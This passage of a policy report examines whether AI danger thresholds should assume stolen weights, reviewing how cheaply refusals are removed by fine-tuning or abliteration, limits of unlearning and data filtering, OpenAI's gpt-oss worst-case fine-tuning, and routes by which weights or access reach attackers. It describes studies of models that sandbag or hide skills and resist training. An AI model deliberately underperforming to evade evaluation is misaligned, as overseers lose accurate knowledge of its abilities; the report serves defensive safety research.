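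Resistance to one method of removing refusals also transfers poorly to another. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained three copies of a model to withstand abliteration. When abliterated, those copies still refused at least 89% of the time, while three copies with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing entirely. Fine-tuning reduced all six to 20% refusals or less within eight steps.

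A defence that adds a few hundred training steps to an attack could still be worth having on a company's own fine-tuning service, where the company can cap training. It delays someone who has the weights by only minutes.

### Deleting a skill after training

Deletion is attractive because a developer could test a finished model first and, if evaluators found that it could help with weapons, remove that ability and release the rest. Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, looked for a method that would remove an ability, survive an attack and leave neighbouring skills intact. They worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters and used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, such as facts about film directors or the ability to program in Perl. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements.

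The Perl experiments show the trade-off. When the researchers edited every layer of the model, the skill eroded slowly and then collapsed. In one run, the share of problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right moment. In later runs, these broad edits often damaged the model's ability in Bash, a related language, before they had removed enough Perl. Editing a single layer worked without significant side effects in all five runs, but fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance each time. Eight programs are too few to teach a programming language, so most of the skill must have survived the edit.

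Facts were also hard to delete. After some of the strongest edits, models were much worse at completing a statement correctly, but they still picked the right answer from a list of candidates for every fact tested. A developer who checked only whether the model could produce an answer would have overestimated how much the edits had deleted.

Developers often train a model at high numerical precision and release its weights at a lower one, and the rounding can undo an edit that changes the weights only slightly. In two of Proud and Fram's tests, the effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the version they had been training. Developers therefore need to test the exact file that an attacker would get. Rounding does not protect against fine-tuning attacks, because an attacker can train with larger updates.

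Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, approach the problem differently. They argue that ordinary unlearning controls what a model says on the day of release, while a developer needs to control what someone can teach it afterwards. In their terms, an attack succeeds if the fine-tuned model meets two conditions:

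F > εf and U > εu

F is the model's skill in the forbidden subject and U is its usefulness at everything else. The developer sets the two ε limits, which are the most forbidden skill it can accept and the least general usefulness that would make the model worth having. A defence works if no attack of the kinds it covers can raise F above the first limit while keeping U at or above the second.

To show the weakness of existing methods, Li and colleagues used a small model that knew nothing about 20 fictional authors. They applied unlearning in advance, using a few facts about each author, and then acted as the attacker by training the model on eight other facts about each. The models reproduced little of these other facts before the attack but still learned them easily. With one method, the score for reproducing them rose from 0.032 to 0.257, and with another it rose from 0.112 to 0.326.

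Li and colleagues' alternative, gradient sealing, first trains a throwaway copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find which internal parts change most. It then adjusts those parts in the real model so that they respond very weakly to further training. They report that sealed models resisted later teaching better than models given earlier unlearning methods, both on the fictional authors and on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge.

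That result is useful, though the earlier methods were easy to improve on. The developer still has to predict which parts of the model an attack will use, and *A Few Steps Further* gives good reason to doubt defences that depend on such predictions. The second condition may also be too generous to the developer, because someone who wants help with one weapon could accept a model that has become bad at everything else and use an ordinary model for the rest. Outside testers need to try longer attacks on gradient sealing before anyone relaxes precautions because of it.

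### Leaving the knowledge out

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has the best record against fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, roughly two thousand books' worth. That was more than ten times what earlier defences applied after training had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

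Data may be a bigger obstacle to an attacker than computing power. A few dozen examples are enough to remove refusals, but teaching a model a subject takes a large collection of relevant, accurate text. Casper and colleagues caution that nobody knows how much of a barrier this is in practice. A state weapons programme presumably has its own collection. Other AI models can supply material too. Kaunismaa and colleagues used a closed model's harmless answers to make an open model better at chemistry.

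The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, but it also removed many harmless documents. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filtering to keep out the same knowledge. It is also hard to catch every relevant document in hundreds of languages. A developer may not discover a mistake until the end of a very expensive training run.

The biggest weakness of filtering is that a model can look up what was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when they were given the relevant text, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. A thief can connect a stolen model to a search engine or give it a folder of papers. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test. If they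 are right, a filtered model would be worse at finding relevant literature as well as at recalling facts.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can build lasting protection when a developer removes an entire scientific or technical domain from the training data. It has done less well with narrow scientific topics and with general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. One version of filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI fine-tuned for dangerous skills in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. So a developer's statement that it filtered the data isn't enough to show that a model is protected, because the protection depends on the details of the filter.

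### What a threshold can assume about a thief

A developer can assume that a thief won't have the model's full abilities only if it has a defence that still works after the weights leave its control. Whether such a defence exists today depends on what the thief wants to do with the model.

| What the thief wants from the model | Best available defence | Reasonable assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to answer harmful requests | Tamper-resistant refusals, which last up to several hundred steps in outside tests | The model never refuses |
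| Knowledge of a whole scientific field, such as biological threats | Filtering before training | The model lacks the knowledge unless the thief can supply it |
| Knowledge of a narrow topic in a field the model otherwise knows | No proven defence | The thief gets everything the model knows |
| Hacking and other skills close to ordinary programming | No proven defence | The thief gets the full skill |

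Filtering therefore helps most with the threshold for amateurs who want to make known biological weapons. They are unlikely to have a specialist library or to know which papers to give the model. An expert team trying to develop something new could put back most of what the filter removes.

Testing a filtered model without specialist documents overstates how much filtering its training data reduces the risk from theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an amateur group with a stolen unfiltered model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With a filtered model, its chance is 2% without specialist documents and 8% with the right ones. If half of such groups would find the documents, the average chance is 5%. Filtering has then halved the risk, although a test without documents would have shown a fivefold reduction. A developer that wants to raise its threshold because of filtering should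 therefore test the filtered model with search tools and relevant papers, and after serious attempts to teach it the missing subject.

Hacking is much harder to filter out, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. A model that had never seen a software vulnerability would be little use for fixing one. The Perl experiments suggest that deletion has a similar problem, since researchers struggled to remove one skill without harming the other even when the skills were two different programming languages. AI research overlaps even more with the programming and mathematics that customers pay for.

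Developers also have to filter the training data before they know how capable the model will be. If a developer finds a dangerous ability only after training, it can retrain the model on filtered data at enormous cost, or try a deletion method that fine-tuning on a few examples may reverse. Otherwise it has to assume that a thief would get the whole ability, and rely on its security to protect the weights.

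## Whether fine-tuning makes a model more capable than its developer measured

A developer may underestimate what a thief could do with its model even if it assumes the thief would get every capability its tests found. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, bring out abilities it has but doesn't show, and teach it new ones. Testing a helpful-only model accounts for the loss of refusals, but the other two effects could still make an attacker's copy more capable than the version the developer tested.

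Suppose a released model completes 5% of a set of dangerous tasks because it refuses most of them, and its helpful-only version completes 40%. An attacker who only removes the refusals gets 40%, as the developer expected. If the attacker's version completes 55%, the extra 15 points come from skill that the evaluators failed to draw out or that the attacker added.

| Effect of fine-tuning | What it usually takes | Does a helpful-only test allow for it? |
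|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | A few dozen harmful examples | Yes |
| Recovering a skill the model doesn't show | Between one and a few hundred good examples of the task | Only if the evaluators find another way to bring the skill out |
| Teaching a new skill | A large collection of accurate material, or many practice tasks with a reliable way to score them | No |

### Recovering a hidden skill

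In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied how well fine-tuning recovers a skill that a test has missed. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could use the password to check a model's full ability.

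Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem. A broad multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn much less from one letter than from a complete solution. Training on examples from one subject also tended to unlock performance in others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

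The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, performance rose but often stayed far below the level the password revealed. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of an early Anthropic test that fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Evaluators without good demonstrations can instead use reinforcement learning to reward the model's successful attempts. This recovered most of the coding skill but worked less well in maths, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so produced few correct solutions to reward.

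A later experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), tested whether evaluators could find hidden skills without knowing in advance which models had them. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. The second team spent 160 hours working on prompts, transcripts and the models' internal activity, and classified one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

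The team was much better at recovering skills than at detecting that a model was hiding them. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance whenever a model was underperforming, although the researchers ran some of these tests only after the game. It also raised some ordinary models' scores by about ten percentage points, for example on a set of difficult science questions, which made it hard to tell a deceptive model from an honest one that the team had tested badly. This distinction matters less for a threshold, because an attacker can use the extra ability regardless of why it was missing from the first test. The ten-point gains are probably somewhat too high, though, because the team kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test.

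When Taylor and colleagues trained the models to answer harmful requests, refusals almost disappeared, but the hidden skills stayed hidden and most scores fell. A helpful-only model could therefore pass a safety test that a fine-tuned copy would fail.

The evidence is mixed. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden skills and found that fine-tuning worked best overall. On programming tasks, it found that training against refusals recovered even the more firmly hidden skills, but prompting did not. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier studies succeeded because their training examples were much closer to the test. If so, developers can't assume that general training to be helpful will bring out every specialised skill.

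People with the weights have other options besides fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a method that changes part of a model's internal activity to match a reference for honest performance. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94% to 101% of the missing performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. A customer who can only send prompts could not use this method.

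These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it sometimes is. In most of them, researchers added the lock at the end of training, to a skill the model had recently practised. In a small test by Greenblatt and colleagues, unlocking models that had learned to hide the skill from the start took two to four times as many examples. Some models may also resist recovery. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), models that researchers had specially trained to withstand reinforcement learning did so on biosecurity and AI research tasks.

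The experiments also don't show how much hidden skill ordinary models have, only that an evaluator can recover a shallowly hidden skill with very few resources. A developer that fine-tunes its model on the dangerous task, as Taylor and colleagues recommend, can therefore remove most of this advantage before a thief can use it.

### Telling recovery from teaching

Test scores alone don't show whether fine-tuning recovered a skill or taught it, because in both cases the model scores low before fine-tuning and high afterward. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much information the model absorbs from the training examples.

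They begin with how well the model predicts each correct answer just before training on it, and express this as a number of bits. If the model gives the answer a probability of one in four, the cost is 2 bits, and if it is almost certain of the answer, the cost is close to zero. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

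EDL stands for excess description length. Each ℓ is the loss on one training example, n is the number of training examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models each train on 100 questions with four options. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and end with a loss of 0.1. The first needs only two examples before its loss drops to 0.1, so its total is 13.8 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 3.8 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 questions, which gives a total of 105 bits and an EDL of 95. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the second needed 25 times as much information. It was probably learning something new, while the first mostly needed to be shown what to do.

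Donoway and colleagues conclude that people with few resources may be able to bring out a skill the model already has, while teaching it a missing one is a higher and more predictable barrier. A companion study, *Bits That Count*, found the same pattern across several model families and in tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Recovering an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a similar level, and sometimes a single example was enough.

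Recovery also requires only very small changes to the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the millions or billions in a model, closed up to half of the gap between a model that has had only its initial training and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it. But a helpful-only model has already had much more training, so it should have less left to recover than these models did.

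Developers could use measurements of how much fine-tuning data it takes to bring out a dangerous skill to decide which attackers to worry about. If a handful of examples is enough, they would need to worry about nearly anyone with the weights, but if it takes thousands of documents, they would need to worry only about people with a specialist collection.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

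OpenAI made the fullest published attempt to find out how much capability an attacker could add by fine-tuning. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

In OpenAI's threat model, an attacker might train the model to stop refusing. OpenAI did this itself by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. A more sophisticated attacker might also train the model in a dangerous field. OpenAI assumed that this attacker had technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. It also assumed that the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

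For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve how the model searched the web while working on a problem. The training data included public and in-house biology questions, as well as laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes. OpenAI included these procedures because the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding such mistakes.

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 contest challenges, in which a competitor breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line and a web browser, but sites containing the solutions were blocked. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

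OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and its own closed model, o3. For biology, it used a helpful-only version of o3.

| Test | Effect of fine-tuning on gpt-oss | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | Rose from 0%, because the released model refused, to above the expert level | Lower | Experts scored about 20% |
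| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | Not a large source of refusals | One point higher | Below the experts' consensus answers, at 80% |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Still short of experts despite targeted training | Lower | Below the experts' 54% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Still short of experts | Lower | Below the 36.4% that marked a strong expert |
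| Professional hacking challenges | Rose slightly, within the margin of error | Three points lower | No human baseline |
| Attacks on simulated company networks | No successes before or after, unless OpenAI gave hints | Neither succeeded without hints | OpenAI expected a professional to solve them all |

Some of these comparisons vary with the version tested. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the release version, reports that o3 was ahead on laboratory know-how as well.

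The largest gain, from zero to above the expert level, came mainly from removing refusals, so testing a helpful-only version of the model would have revealed most of it. OpenAI attributes most of the fine-tuned model's improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. A thorough evaluator could have measured the effect of both without training the model on biology.

The hacking results isolate the effect of specialised training better, because the original model never refused these tasks and browsing didn't help much. The fine-tuned model chose not to search in 74% of its attempts, and a search produced useful information in only 4%. The specialised training made little difference. OpenAI also tried fine-tuning the model on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, and having it choose among several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points.

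OpenAI attributes gpt-oss's failures to general weaknesses. The model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. It had already trained extensively on tasks that required these skills, so training on a few hundred hacking challenges could add little.

Repeated attempts might have helped an attacker more than fine-tuning did. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could feasibly make that many tries when searching a copy of a program for flaws, but doing so against a live system would be much riskier because its owner could notice.

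OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability in biology or hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3 on average. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open-weight model performed close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most biology tests.

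OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models that it hadn't fine-tuned, though an attacker could have improved those too. The comparison is therefore cautious in one respect, because it could overstate how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. An equally determined effort to fine-tune DeepSeek might have closed that gap.

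Comparing the model with o3 is less reassuring. Although o3 was below "High", it was close to the threshold in biology, so a score below o3's may leave little margin. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated another product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in that field. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its scores were uncertain by several percentage points, so small differences between gpt-oss and o3 are weak evidence of a difference in capability.

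Fine-tuning has produced larger gains elsewhere, so the small effects in OpenAI's study are not a general limit on what it can add. Kaunismaa and colleagues improved an open model by fine-tuning it on Claude's chemistry answers. That model already didn't refuse, so a helpful-only test would not have revealed the gain.

### What METR checked

OpenAI asked outside specialists to review its method before the release. One of them, METR, published its account of the review in October 2025. METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve publication, though METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

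METR could recommend additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, but only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. It did not assess gpt-oss's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR first saw a draft of the method, details of the training data, and results from an earlier trial on o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the reviewers' comments.

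METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test on errors in published laboratory procedures. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Whether OpenAI classed a model as "High" could therefore depend heavily on this one test.

OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It added the training data with inserted mistakes, described the assumed attacker more clearly, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of skill. It also showed how results changed with more attempts or computation. METR counted five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented, and eight of the 17 overall.

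The remaining urgent recommendation was for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for setting them. METR could therefore improve the measurement of gpt-oss but could not check where the result fell relative to the danger threshold, and even readers who accept every score in the study have to trust OpenAI that the scores were low enough.

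METR also wasn't asked about people with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker. Its example is a biology start-up that, without intending any harm, retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the new weights. Someone with little money or skill could then download an ability that had cost the start-up a great deal to add.

### Matching OpenAI's methods

Most attackers could not reproduce OpenAI's experiment. The company used the internal software that it uses to train its own reasoning models, and it worked with specialists to produce some of its biology data. OpenAI says that assembling some of the datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Its fine-tuned model is therefore likely to be more capable than anything an amateur could make from stolen or downloaded weights.

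Money is less of an obstacle for a state or a large company. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost $6.3 million, within the budget range OpenAI gave its hypothetical attacker. Even $1 million would buy about a sixth of those hours. Such an attacker would mainly lack people who know how to use the processors, though a rival AI company or a well-funded state laboratory might have them too.

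Well-resourced attackers could also try things that OpenAI didn't. OpenAI says it used a fairly small collection of training tasks and simple software around the model, and didn't try to add large amounts of knowledge by resuming the initial training. It offers some evidence that restoring the biology material it had filtered out would not bring quick gains. o4-mini had trained on about twice as much of this material as gpt-oss, and did about as well in biology after OpenAI removed its refusals. But an attacker with unpublished specialist data could add more than OpenAI had removed.

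Attackers with very little money can also improve a model. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on a single advanced processor, costing less than $36. They used an open model with 32 billion parameters and allowed no help from people or stronger models. The model's score on high-school hacking challenges improved by more than 40% from a baseline of 58%.

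Fine-tuning was one of five methods the researchers tried. After training on 33 of its own successful attempts, the model did better on new challenges. Training for twice as long made its solutions less varied, so it did worse when it had many attempts. In the most cost-effective method, which involved no training, the model read its failed attempt and rewrote its own instructions before trying again.

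Part of the headline gain came from retrying, because the baseline allowed one attempt per challenge and the best methods allowed several. An attacker can retry against a copied program, but often not against a live website that locks out repeated failures. Even so, Wei and colleagues make a good case that evaluators should increase the number of attempts until the score stops rising. Otherwise, evaluators may attribute a gain to fine-tuning when a customer could have achieved it through repeated prompting alone.

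Attackers can also wait for researchers to publish better methods. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats a testing team as a substitute for the people who might misuse a model. A team of 100 full-time contractors could reasonably stand in for all the likely lone terrorists, since it has more people and probably more skill, but no team can stand in for everyone who will publish AI research over the next few years.

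Redwood Research notes that repeating the evaluation as methods improve is enough only while the developer keeps its software secure. OpenAI's 2025 study, for example, could not have measured what someone could do with gpt-oss using training software, data and teacher models from late 2026.

Any margin a developer leaves for later methods should vary by skill. Attackers are likely to gain more from new methods in subjects where computers can score the model's attempts than in laboratory work, where testing a procedure may take weeks.

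### Today's stronger models

Most of the published measurements are of old or small models. There is much less public evidence about how far fine-tuning would raise the dangerous abilities of the leading closed models of 2026. Developers may have measured this privately, but outsiders can't without the weights or a suitable fine-tuning service. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that established methods can't give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks.

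Fine-tuning may produce smaller gains on current models. OpenAI thought gpt-oss had little to gain because it had already been through so much reinforcement learning. Developers still train newer models heavily on programming and long tasks, so a thief would probably struggle to improve those general skills. Larger models also cost more to train, and a thief who can barely run a stolen model won't be able to experiment with it for long.

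Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on human demonstrations becomes unreliable when a model's hidden skills exceed those of the demonstrators. Redwood Research adds that a model may do worse by imitating people than by using methods that suit it better. These problems affect evaluators as well as attackers, so they could reduce what a thief gains from fine-tuning and make the developer's estimate of the model's capability less reliable.

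Other changes could make the gains from fine-tuning larger. In 2025, gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it managed its time and tools badly. Newer models are much better at carrying out long tasks, and OpenAI has since classed one as "Critical" for its hacking ability. A model that no longer fails for such general reasons could instead be limited by a lack of specialised knowledge, and specialised training could then help it more than it helped gpt-oss.

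Weapons work is a likely area for fine-tuning to raise a model's capability above what its developer measured. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make a model as good at programming as it can be, but they avoid training it to make weapons. A current model may therefore be close to its limit in software and further from it in dangerous biology. This is only a plausible guess, since gpt-oss still fell short of the experts after OpenAI trained it specifically on laboratory errors.

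A small gain can also matter more than it used to. Four more points could take a model across a threshold if it was just below, though not if it was far below. If a model has already crossed the threshold in a helpful-only test, the possible gain from fine-tuning matters only for the next threshold up.

The gpt-oss study offers almost no direct evidence on whether fine-tuning makes a model better at AI research. OpenAI tested the released and helpful-only versions on programming and research tasks, and both fell well short of "High", but it did not fine-tune the model on those tasks. It reasoned that a model so far from the threshold, with so much relevant training already, was unlikely to gain substantially from a little more. That choice was sensible in 2025, but it leaves little guidance about a stolen model that can already do much of a researcher's work.

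## The argument for assuming a thief, premise by premise

If fine-tuning adds little to most models' abilities, the main thing a thief gains is a copy that never refuses and that nobody can switch off. The argument for setting danger thresholds with that copy in mind has five premises:

1. Someone will probably gain the weights, or fine-tuning access, while the model is still dangerous.
2. The model's safeguards will then fail.
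3. That actor, or someone they supply, wants to cause catastrophic harm and is able to do it with the model's help.
4. The model adds substantially to what other available models and tools already allow.
5. Nobody can reverse the loss or build defences against it in time.

The conclusion is that thresholds should describe the model without safeguards. Testing a helpful-only version makes sense whoever the developer expects to use the model, but this conclusion goes further. It means that if an unguarded copy would be dangerous, filters for customers can't make the model acceptable, and the developer has to either secure the weights against every relevant thief or stop.

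Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, should give all five about a 33% chance of being true together. But a one-in-three chance of contributing to a catastrophe is very high, so the argument can justify a lower threshold even for someone who thinks at least one premise is probably false.

### Getting the weights and removing the safeguards

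The public record doesn't show that theft is probable for any single model. Nobody has confirmed that an outside attacker copied a closed model's weights, and new customers can no longer fine-tune OpenAI's strongest models through its service. A thief also has to act before open-weight models match the closed model.

However, a state would keep a successful theft secret, and Anthropic says that no leading developer can currently keep out the most capable attackers. Each new model is at risk from the end of its training, which may be months before release. If thieves had an independent 5% chance of stealing each model, they would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one of the next ten. A developer can therefore doubt that theft is probable and still have good reason to plan for it.

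The second premise has much better support, because stolen weights don't include the filters on the developer's servers, and removing the model's refusals costs very little. The best objection is that a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, but that mainly hinders amateurs who want biological weapons.

### Who can steal and who would gain

The third premise is hard to support because the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are rarely the people who could steal it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety, companies' thresholds converge on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use biological weapons. Google reasons that such people, who have low to medium resources, are probably less of a threat to its weights than even a crime syndicate.

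*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates who would gain from AI help. It covers individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. In its main scenario, AI coaches people through the laboratory work and helps them plan the attack, and no further protections are in place.

| People | Number worldwide | Able to make a virus in a laboratory now | Able with AI help |
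|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

After further adjustments, Righetti estimates that the number of people who could engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by an attack with an engineered virus rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk grows less than the number of capable people because Righetti assumes that trained biologists are more likely to try than the newcomers are. Righetti also assumes that AI help makes the newcomers more likely to try, doubling the share of capable graduates who would do so in a given year from 3 to 6 in 100 million.

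These numbers depend heavily on judgement. Righetti's 90% range for the second probability is 0.15% to 13%, although six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records gave similar central estimates (0.1% rising to 0.6%). The pattern still supports Google's position, because nearly all the additional people are outside specialist biology and very few of them could break into a data centre.

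Some may also lack the practical ability to use what the model tells them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that information may not be enough without laboratory access and materials. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case is good evidence that a determined loner can master difficult procedures, but weaker evidence about work with viruses, which demands different skills.

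The main reply to the mismatch is that amateurs don't have to steal a model if someone else leaks, sells or gives them a copy. A leak is the simplest route, because once a model's weights are online, as a Meta model's were in 2023, amateurs can download them without the skill needed to steal them.

Resale has a precedent in hacking tools. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) describes a kit for breaking into iPhones that passed from a commercial surveillance operation to a government-backed attacker. By December 2025, ten months after its first known appearance, financially motivated criminals operating from China had it. Nobody has established how it changed hands. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that a division of the American contractor L3Harris built at least part of the kit, and that an employee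 seems to have sold it to the Russian government. If so, an insider sold the kit to a state, and it later reached criminals who probably could not have built it themselves.

Covert access to AI models already has a market too. In May 2026, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. It traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later began sending biology requests to more permissive models. The platform evaded Anthropic's controls for the scientists, so they didn't need to know how. A reseller with stolen weights could offer the same service, and Anthropic would have no accounts to ban.

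Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release and took a harsher view. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. The research could serve either medicine or weapons, so the published details don't show who is right.

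A state can also be both thief and user, in which case there is no mismatch. A Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted used Claude to automate much of its work and stole, among other things, a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. An organisation like that steals technology routinely and already knows what it would do with a better model. It is less clear whether it would pass the model on. A government has a strong reason not to equip an amateur who might start an epidemic, because the disease could reach its own people. It would have less to fear from helping a friendly criminal group with hacking.

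The importance of these routes depends on who the thief is. Let tᵢ be the chance that a thief of kind i gets the weights, and sᵢ the chance that the copy then reaches amateurs. When these chances are small, the overall chance that amateurs get a copy is roughly

q ≈ Σ tᵢ · sᵢ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 20% chance of stealing a model and, if it does, a 2% chance of letting it reach amateurs. A disgruntled employee has a 1% chance of stealing it and, if so, a 50% chance of publishing it. The chance that the model reaches amateurs is then 0.4% through the state and 0.5% through the employee, so the employee adds slightly more to the risk from amateurs despite being one-twentieth as likely to steal the model.

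Google is therefore right that an amateur is unlikely to be the thief, but amateurs might still get a copy. The security it recommends for weapons includes extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, who may well be the thieves most likely to publish or sell. The remaining weakness is that a state could lose control of what it stole, as may have happened with Coruna.

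### What a stolen model adds

A stolen copy of a model does little extra harm if the thief could have downloaded a model nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in general ability was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in hacking is somewhat longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the leading open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Casper and colleagues cite older research that puts the general lag at 6 to 12 months.

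On these figures, theft mostly brings forward a danger that open-weight models would create anyway. If stolen weights were resold and took ten months to reach criminals, as the iPhone kit did, open-weight models would probably have caught up by then. If the thief published the weights immediately, anyone could use them for the whole period before open-weight models caught up.

How much a head start matters depends on what defenders can do with the time. Six months may be enough to find and repair many software flaws, so losing that time could leave those flaws open to attack. If a defence against a new virus takes years to build, four months make less difference, and the eventual open-weight release is the larger problem. Neither of Epoch AI's comparisons measures weapons biology, where the lag could be longer if developers of open-weight models remove biological material from their training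 data.

When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to marginal risk, meaning how much the model would add to existing technology, because it would have few ways to intervene after publishing the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

The more serious problem is that every developer can make the same excuse. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly referred to risk relative to competitors' models. If each one relaxes its protections because another has, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. The practice also makes a gradual increase in risk, or "risk creep",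 more likely.

Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

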